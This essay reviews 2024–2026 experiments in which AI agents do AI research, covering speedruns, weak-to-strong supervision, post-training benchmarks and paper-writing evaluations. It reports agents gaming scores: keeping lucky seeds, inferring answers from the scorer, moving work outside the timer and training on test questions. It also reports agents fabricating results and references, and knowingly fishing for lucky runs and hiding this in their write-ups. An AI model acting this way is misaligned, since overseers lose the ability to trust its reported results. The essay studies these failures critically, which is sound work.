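In one night the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss, measured per byte of text instead of per token, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run it tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same changes also made a larger model 11% faster to train. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

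Karpathy had already spent months tuning this setup by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. The agent still found some plain oversights. Notes on an interview with him, *No Priors Podcast* (2026), list a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, a group of weights he had forgotten to regularise, and poor settings for AdamW. Few people have more experience of training small language models, so this is good evidence that even experts miss easy improvements. The agent tested 700 changes in two days, and about one in 35 worked. Karpathy's own guesses would probably succeed more often, but he would test far fewer in that time.

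Some critics replied that companies have used automatic tuning for years. Karpathy answered that the older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up. The first round supports him only weakly, since an older tuning program might have found many of the same bad settings. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project. It did more tuning but also made changes to the architecture that worked, and the training time fell again, to 1.65 hours.

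The loop keeps a change after a single better score, so a few of the 20 changes were probably lucky. One user worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set, as the agent gradually adapted the model to it. It is reassuring that the larger model trained faster, because luck on a small model should not carry over, but this shows only that the 20 changes helped as a group. Nobody measured what Karpathy would have found in two more days, so the result doesn't show whether the agent did better than an expert would have.

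### Equal budgets for people and agents

METR had made a stricter comparison in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that both agents and human experts attempted. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

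The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the starting code, but a few were excellent. On a task to speed up a kernel, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

METR has since explained this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. If agents can make only some kinds of improvement, they will find those quickly and cheaply, then gain little from further spending. People are slower but keep finding improvements that the agents can't.

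METR (2026) then turned the pattern into a measure, the *expenditure horizon*. If people gain 1% for every *h* dollars, and an agent that spends *x* dollars gains *g(x)* per cent, the horizon is the budget at which

g(x) = x / h

Below this budget the agent is better value, and above it people are.

METR tried the measure on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. The optimiser Muon came out of this contest. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates that cutting the time by a further 1% takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contestants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

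Six agents started from the March 2026 record, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster.

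The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of these two agents' changes were worth adopting, but those changes accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speedup. Most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs". After studying step times in its logs, GPT-5.5 also rewrote the code that loads the training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". Some of the rejected changes worked only because they fitted the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the loss touched 3.28.

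The horizons are very sensitive to the human figure. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because METR left out what people had spent on chips, while experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. But METR doubted that cheaper experiments would have led the agents to larger gains. That fits the apple-picking account, in which an agent stops because it has run out of ideas it can use.

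### 153 runs without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), published a few weeks later, covered 153 runs by 18 models. These newer models ran for longer and did not level off as early, and some runs lasted more than a week. The study used a different track of the nanoGPT speedrun, one that counts training steps instead of time. The architecture and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and starting weights.

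Each agent had a machine with eight chips, the training script, a rulebook and an instruction never to stop or ask for help. It had no internet access, so it had to rely on what the model had learned in training. The well-tuned baseline in the script took 3,290 steps. People had reached 2,600, though that speedrun record was not yet official.

To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. This implies seed noise of about 0.0013, since

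0.00141 ≈ 3.1 × 0.0013 / √8

where 0.00141 is the extra margin and 3.1 standard errors correspond to one chance in a thousand. Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of the distance to the human record it covered:

gap closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 did best. It reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, a saving of 564 out of a possible 690, or 81.7%. These are some of the other results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

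| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

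Most of the remaining models closed between 7% and 34% of the gap, and one set no valid record at all.

The final scores exaggerate some of the differences, because the runs were not equally long. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each model, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising. After that first day, Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, but two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, so it is hard to say which model is better. Both lead GPT-5.5 by too much for variation between runs to explain, and the order of the models hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared them after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours.

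Fable 5 made about half of its progress in the first day and the other half over the next week. Its returns diminished, but it was still finding improvements long after the agents in RE-Bench had fallen behind. In nine days it got four fifths of the way to the human record. That is a good result for a single agent that saw none of the human proposals, because the record was set by a community whose members could read and build on one another's work.

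Agents did much worse in a similar test by the company Intology. According to Prime Intellect, they had about 2.7 days on one machine, also without the internet, and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. Some of the weaker models in Prime Intellect's own test did about as badly, so the choice of model may explain much of the difference.

### What the stronger agents did differently

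Nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas. They kept the learning rate high for longer, limited how large the weights and updates could become, and averaged the weights near the end of training. The differences came from how they ran and interpreted their experiments.

Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful way of normalising updates because of a scaling error in its own code. The weaker models also discarded gains too small to pass the test alone, although several such gains together might have passed it.

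Stronger models repeated a borderline result on three seeds, and used eight only when they judged from their estimate of the noise that the extra seeds were worthwhile. The rulebook's noise figure was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on that figure, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the table.

In 42 runs the agent also found that training the same recipe twice on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the chips' arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. These differences are much smaller than seed noise. An agent that knows this can test two recipes on the same seed, so that any luck they share cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two recipes' losses from seed to seed, the number of runs needed is 1 − ρ times the usual number. With a correlation of 0.9, a comparison that would have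 taken 27 runs of each recipe takes about 3.

The best agents also went back to ideas that had failed, since a change that didn't help an earlier version of the recipe may help once other parts have changed. Opus 5 returned to an optimiser setting that it had tuned before and set a new record. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs that were harmful separately but useful together, which a search that keeps only individually helpful changes would miss.

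Several agents tested their ideas on small simulations before trying them in a training run. Kimi K3, for example, looked for better coefficients for a calculation inside Muon. Its coefficients were far more accurate than the standard ones in the simulation, but they raised the loss by about 0.002 in training. The agent accepted the result and changed its explanation, which many people would find hard to do after such an elegant calculation.

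The work required no unusual insight, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 seem to have done well largely by working steadily through the tedious steps that human researchers often skip.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled ones in the published literature. This surprised Prime Intellect, because the models clearly understood the optimisers they were changing. The company could not tell whether the lack of new ideas was a limit of the models or an effect of the contest, which rewards small, safe steps.

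### Agents that could read other people's work

Prime Intellect had cut off internet access partly because, in its earlier experiment in May 2026, agents had relied heavily on other contestants' work. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks on the same step-counting track and could read the community's latest proposals. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both better than the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect reported these as new records.

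The agents had a lot of help from people, who intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to correct rule violations or to stop an agent from concentrating too much on one method. People also had to restart Opus 4.7, which kept reporting that it had exhausted every option and then waiting for instructions, once for two and a half hours. After one restart, it looked at the public proposals again and found Contra-Muon, a new variant of Muon that became an important part of its best recipe.

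People had meanwhile overtaken the agents, which regained the lead only in a last session that built on the newer human work. By August people were far ahead again, at 2,600. In another session, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that were not already on the leaderboard, in papers or in the agents' earlier work, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It cut the step count to 2,950 when it could read other people's work, and to 3,234 when it could not. It also had much more time and some human guidance in the first case, so access to ideas can't explain the whole difference. Still, it seems likely that people supplied most of the new ideas and that the agents mainly combined and tuned them.

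But people in the contest also relied heavily on borrowed ideas. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records of the main speedrun, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3, and new inventions a factor of only 1.6. Inventions became more common later, when there was less left to borrow.

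Four of those records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but they did not look very different from a random sample of recent human records. In one, the agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Perhaps the agents' lack of new ideas matters less than it seems, at least until they have used up the existing ones.

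### Nine agents on a problem in AI safety

Agents have done much better than people on some problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave a team of agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

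A model with half a billion weights judged which of two chat replies was better, and a model with 4 billion weights had to learn from these judgements, many of them wrong. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test questions. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

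Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best of these scored 0.23. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, but they posted their findings on a shared forum and could copy one another's code.

The difference in scores is large, but the researchers were tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. The two researchers also spent less time, about 112 hours in total if they worked eight hours a day, which is a seventh of what the agents spent. So the experiment doesn't show that Claude is better than these researchers at inventing methods. But $18,000 bought a far better result than the obvious approach of having people tune published methods, and that may be what matters to someone who wants the problem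 solved.

The researchers helped the agents by giving each one a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these directions, most of the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as training the model on its own predictions, and made slower progress. The researchers' judgement was less useful for predicting which directions would work, since the agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail.

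The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could gradually adapt to the test questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data that had not been used to develop them. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor there.

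Transfer to a larger model was less successful. When the team applied another of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected that they had adapted the method badly. They did not try the one that had scored 0.97, so it is still unknown whether that method works on large models.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some kept the random seeds that happened to score best, some exploited accidental patterns in the data, and some worked out correct answers from the scoring system's replies. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

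### A record for CIFAR-10, with some cheating

Cheating was an even bigger problem in the 2026 experiment that produced the unacknowledged CIFAR-10 training time of 1.828 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts without internet access. They started from the Hiverge record, which took 1.98 seconds on the experimenters' equipment. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it.

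Fable 5 appeared to cut the time by 22%. But about two thirds of that gain came from changes that did not make training more efficient, such as moving work outside the timed part of the program. When the experimenters removed these changes from its best program and ran it 200 times, it averaged 1.828 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6%.

The real part of the improvement came mostly from training on shrunken pictures at first and moving to full size later. This takes a few extra steps, but the early steps need so much less computation that the total falls. Researchers had long used this method on larger pictures, but no public CIFAR-10 record had included it. Four of Fable 5's five attempts found some version of it. Opus 4.8 also listed the idea, but it wrongly recalled that existing programs already used it and never ran the experiment.

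When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started instead from an older program by Keller Jordan, they reported gains of about 23%. The experimenters had lengthened that program's training schedule so that it would reliably reach the required 94% accuracy. Most of the gains came from shortening the schedule again, which shows how easily a starting point with a lot of room for improvement can make an agent look good.

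All three models bent the rules, Fable 5 most often and most inventively. It frequently did so after finishing its legitimate work, when the scaffold prompted it to continue. In its notes, it called only some of its speedups "genuine", so it seems to have recognised the difference but not seen it as a reason to stop.

### From a base model to an assistant in ten hours

Speedruns test only the first stage of training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) introduced a benchmark for post-training. An agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the score of a small base model, which has been through only that first stage, on a given test. According to Epoch AI, the agent may use any data and method but gets no starter code or human help. The benchmark has seven tests, including mathematics, programming, health questions and the correct use of software tools, and uses four base models with between 1 and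 4 billion weights.

The final score is a weighted average in which

weight of a test ∝ 1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the finished version that the base model's developer released. Tests on which the developer's post-training made less difference get more weight.

The base models average 7.5 and the official models 51.1. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2, which closed 36% of this gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2 and the TrainExplorer system had reached 39.0, which closed 72% of the gap.

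TrainExplorer is a scaffold around GLM-5.2, a model that scored only 31.7 in an ordinary coding scaffold. It first lists possible training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the recipe at a time, which shows what caused each gain. Agents without it tended to keep their first strategy and adjust the details. They switched strategy in 9.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer.

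*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) also got better results by building human experience into the scaffold. It gave agents fixed procedures for data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9. The weak-to-strong team, however, had found that agents did better without a prescribed workflow. One explanation is that the weak-to-strong workflow fixed the order of the research, whereas much of the *AutoTrainess* scaffold consisted of reliable tools for routine jobs that agents often got wrong. The agents also used different models, and a stronger model may need less guidance.

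Small differences on this benchmark mean little. *TrainExplorer* lists GPT-5.4 at 19.0, while Yu and colleagues measured 23.2 with the same basic scaffold. That 4.2-point difference is larger than TrainExplorer's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but much too small to explain the rise in scores since March.

Agents already beat the official models on the tool-use test, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4 and the official models scored 85.0. The agents are far behind in open-ended conversation (at most 37, compared with 70) and competition mathematics (at most 12, compared with 29). The base models score almost nothing on tool use, probably in part because they haven't learned the required format, and ten hours is enough to train them to use it.

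The official models are an imperfect standard for comparison, though. Their developers had far more time and computing power, but they had to make one model that was good at many tasks, while an agent can concentrate on a single test. Some agents also cheated in the March experiments, for example by training on the test questions or submitting an official model they had downloaded.

### Where agents beat the experts

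| Task | Human comparison | Agents' time | Result | What people had specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Karpathy's months of tuning by hand | 2 days | 11% faster on a larger model | Training code, score, length of each experiment |
| RE-Bench (2024) | Experts with equal time | 2 to 32 hours | Agents ahead at 2 hours, experts at 8 and 32 | Seven tasks with starting code and scores |
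| nanoGPT, training time (METR) | About $2,500 of work per 1% | Up to 5 days, $10,000 | At most about 1.5% faster | Starting record, target loss, chips |
| nanoGPT, steps, with public work (Prime Intellect) | 2,990 steps | 2 weeks | 2,930 steps, later overtaken | Rules, architecture and data, plus about 100 interventions |
| nanoGPT, steps, no internet (Prime Intellect) | 2,600 steps | Up to 8.7 days | 2,726 steps | Rules, architecture and data, baseline, test for noise |
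| Weak-to-strong supervision | PGR of 0.23 after 7 days by two researchers | 5 days, 800 agent-hours | PGR of 0.97 | Score, data, baselines, starting directions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | 2.59 seconds, then 1.98 by an AI system | 100 million tokens per attempt | 1.828 seconds after removal of false gains | Starting program, target accuracy, chip |
| PostTrainBench (*TrainExplorer*) | Official models, 51.1 | 10 hours per model and test | 39.0 | Base models, tests, time limit |

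The agents clearly won where people had put in fairly little effort. Karpathy was one person working on his own project, and the weak-to-strong researchers spent a week on methods that others had designed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where dozens of people had competed for up to two years, the agents made small gains, approached the record, or held it briefly with the help of other people's ideas. CIFAR-10 is a partial exception, because AI systems have now beaten a record that skilled people had worked hard on. But even there, no one had yet tried a well-known trick from a neighbouring field.

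This is roughly what one would expect if agents are good at finding what people have overlooked and less good at going beyond what anyone knows. Most research problems have had much less attention than the nanoGPT speedrun, so agents may have a lot to find. But the training recipes of leading AI companies are probably among the most thoroughly tuned programs in the world, so gains there would be harder to find.

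The time limit matters less than it did in 2024, when the experts overtook the agents within a working day. In 2026 the best agent was still improving after a week. But more time also gives an agent more chances to exploit faults in the score. People did most of the work of preventing or catching this, by repeating runs, writing stricter rules and reading the agents' code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having ideas to designing scores that agents can raise only by doing what people want.

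## AI agents given an open research question

In the nanoGPT speedrun, the organisers choose the question, the target loss and the test for seed noise, and each training run shows the agent whether its last change helped. Much of AI research starts without any of this. For example, a team might want to know whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that developers could adjust one at a time. No verifier can score the answer, so the team has to decide which traits to study, how to measure them, and what result would count against the idea.

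The team also has to decide when to give up. If an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong, the measure may be poor, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. When a speedrun agent's change fails, it loses one run and can restore the old code and try something else. But a team that misreads a failure in the personality project may drop a good idea or spend months on a bad one.

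Researchers who test agents on an open research question like this need someone to judge the results. They have relied on conference reviewers, AI reviewers, and people who had already spent months on the same question.

### Papers that pass peer review

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 for anonymous review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

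These results showed that an AI system could produce a complete paper that reviewers found plausible, but not how reliably it could do so. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, there would be an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 accepted. Sakana's result is easier to interpret because the number of entries is known, but one acceptance from three workshop submissions is still very little evidence. Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS tells them to examine the main arguments, not to verify every line. The two NeurIPS committees often disagreed even about papers written by people.

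Reviewers skip some checks, and outsiders usually can't do those checks themselves. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of 24 systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. There was a reported check that the results were new for only 38% of the systems.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how much difference such checking makes. They had three agents write papers in 13 fields of computer science, with three attempts per field, which produced 117 papers at about $9 each. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. An AI tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer then scored the manuscripts without seeing the experiments. For comparison, it also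 scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR in 2025:

| Papers | Average score from the AI tool | Average score from human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| Human, rejected | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | – |
| Codex | 4.93 | – |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | – |

Claude Code's papers appear to match the average human submission, which would score about 5.42, but the reviewing tool hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones. The gap between accepted and rejected papers was 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores and only 0.25 points in the tool's. Zhang and colleagues also read the tool's comments and classified them as acceptances or rejections. By that measure, the tool accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected and 41% of Claude Code's papers.

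Scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code and 0.42 for Codex when the reviewers could also see the code and logs. These reviewers were the same three agents, but two of the researchers also inspected every paper. The reported numbers did not match the experimental output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Invented references appeared in 8%, 36% and 72%, respectively. Codex had the lowest rates of both problems, but many of its experiments were too small to support a conclusion. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

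The agents spent only 4 to 13 hours on each paper, so thin experiments are not very surprising. But Zhang and colleagues repeated the work on a faster chip and concluded that computing power was not the main obstacle. The large differences between agents suggest that fabrication is a fault of particular models rather than an inevitable result of having AI systems write papers.

### Two unpublished papers

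Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents much more time and money, and used better-informed judges. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's own authors, who know the problem well, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about personality traits. If developers train a model to be more cheerful and then subtract the original weights from the new ones, the difference is a direction that represents cheerfulness. The agent had to find out whether such directions could measure and control a model's personality, whether they were independent of each other, and whether they affected behaviour that the training had not targeted.

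The other paper, from a team that included Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about models such as TabPFN, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning if the new data differ from the examples, as when a hospital begins to treat different patients. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm could use the model's internals but not the correct labels for the new data.

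Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPU experiments, access to the web, and six days, including a 24-hour extension the researchers granted near the end. It could ask for criticism from a subagent (a second copy of the model) that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research.

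The original authors rejected both papers. David Africa gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents did much better at engineering than the coauthors had expected. Nine of the 11 who answered the question had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and solved every technical problem except the fault in the scaffold. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and repaired them.

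The agents' first ideas were also reasonable. Both graders thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, and Africa was interested in an agent's finding that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. If agents can do the engineering and have reasonable ideas, they must be failing somewhere in the work between the two.

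### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, including poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. The personality agent chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. Africa objected that the traits seemed hand-picked and the measure possibly circular. A model trained on text full of cheerful words will use more cheerful words, whether or not anything deeper has changed. When the agent extended the work to ten traits, its results did not hold up.

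The agents also failed to respond creatively to criticism. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Where a person might have replaced the word lists or found a better dataset, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but dull. They also gave too much weight to the most favourable reviewer, the Stanford tool that Zhang and colleagues found could barely tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

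The agents rarely abandoned a whole approach and started again. The TabPFN agent tried six ways of using the model's internal signals, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that no such method would help. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

A rough calculation shows why a few failed experiments support such a conclusion so poorly. Let *p* be the chance that an idea is good before anyone tests it, *s* the chance that the test detects a good idea, and *f* the chance that a bad idea passes. After a failed test, the chance that the idea is good after all is

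p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If *p* is 30%, *f* is 5%, and the experiment is small, with *s* at only 40%, a failure lowers the chance that an idea is good from 30% to 21%. If six independent ideas all fail such a test, there is still a 76% chance that at least one of them is good. With larger experiments that detect 90% of good ideas, that chance would be 23%. These numbers are invented. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals the agent tried don't help, so the agent was probably right to drop those six. But it had no good reason to rule out the signals it hadn't tried.

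The agents also managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and it finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but only one used it.

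### A repeat with another model

To see whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol had the same time and budget. If it stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent Sol the comments and prompted it to continue.

Sol repeated most of the failures. Its experiments were too small, it contributed no new method, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. Sol also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and by the time it began to test one at a larger scale, it could afford little more than a hurried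 write-up.

Opus 4.8 stopped with money and time to spare, but stopping early seems unlikely to be the main reason its paper was weak. Sol had a scaffold that kept it working, and it used its whole budget, yet its paper had much the same weaknesses.

### How much two papers can show

The study's five runs, two of them pilots, all addressed the same two questions. The consistent failures are good evidence of how these models handle those questions, but weaker evidence about AI research in general. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions suited to a full NeurIPS paper. Many useful projects are more routine, and agents might do better at those.

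The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, both of which may have affected their judgement. Africa wrote, in a side comment he would have left out of an official review, that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. An outside reviewer could not have known this. But his objections to the traits and the word lists don't depend on this inside knowledge, and the AI reviewer that saw only the manuscript made similar ones. This agreement is only modest support, since nobody showed that reviewer a good paper, and it might reject everything.

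A bigger weakness is that no people attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original authors had months and used far more computing time. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions, so falling short of its standard after six days does not show that an agent is worse than a typical researcher. But scores of 1 and 2 are very low, and the graders complained mainly about the choice and interpretation of experiments, not their number.

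Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 instead of the stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5 might have done better, since it was the more inventive of the two in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. More reasoning helped. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the graders.

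The scaffold was probably less important. A fault in it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of what it had in memory each time, but the two papers failed in similar ways. The researchers had also tried to improve the scaffold by having Fable 5 study the pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, which was one of the problems it was supposed to correct.

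In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, study leaders Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves explosively, and that this view could have influenced the work. They recruited coauthors who disagree with them and published the reviews. Some of these coauthors think the agents became locked into their early conclusions rather than lacking creativity. The remedy may depend on which explanation is right, since an agent that is merely stuck might do better after a fresh start.

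### Rediscovering a training method

A shadow evaluation depends on expert opinion, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval has a measurable goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents the evaluation, in which an agent has to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong baseline. Epoch AI compares the technique's gain with that of a recent human technique the model has never seen. The evaluation leaves the method open, so the agent has to think of the idea, build it, decide which experiments to trust, and judge when to change course.

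The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may receive only a low score for the whole attempt, even though a few tokens caused the failure. SDPO also uses feedback such as the error message. The same model rereads its attempt with the feedback in view and gives every token a new probability. Training then moves its ordinary predictions towards these better-informed ones. Roughly, the signal for each token is

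log p(token, given the problem, the feedback and the earlier tokens) − log p(token, given the problem and the earlier tokens)

If a token had a probability of 0.20 before the feedback and 0.05 after it, the signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. A token that still looks right keeps about the same probability. The model thus gets a signal for each token instead of one score for thousands of them, and after training it no longer needs the feedback to avoid the mistake.

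Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, the equivalent of one chip running for 125 days, and cut off their internet access. It scored them by

share of the human gain = (agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

On a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training time. The gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

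In the summary published under the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) report that both models made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. This is the same error as announcing the best of 20 useless variants, but the transcripts show that both models knew what they were doing. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described their new mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the older work behind them.

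Sol had behaved differently in the shadow evaluation, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Opus 4.8 was also honest there. When an AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments, it ran a fair comparison with a rival method and reported that the result overturned its main claim. The goals may explain the difference. The goal in InnovationEval was a higher score, which an agent can get by luck, while the goal in the shadow evaluation was a paper that would survive criticism, which rewards caution. This is only a guess because there were so few runs, but it suggests that Sol's honesty depends on the task, so people would need to check its work even if it had been honest before.

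### When the models already knew the answer

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could therefore no longer properly test whether these models would come up with the idea themselves, but their results were useful for judging how well they could carry it out.

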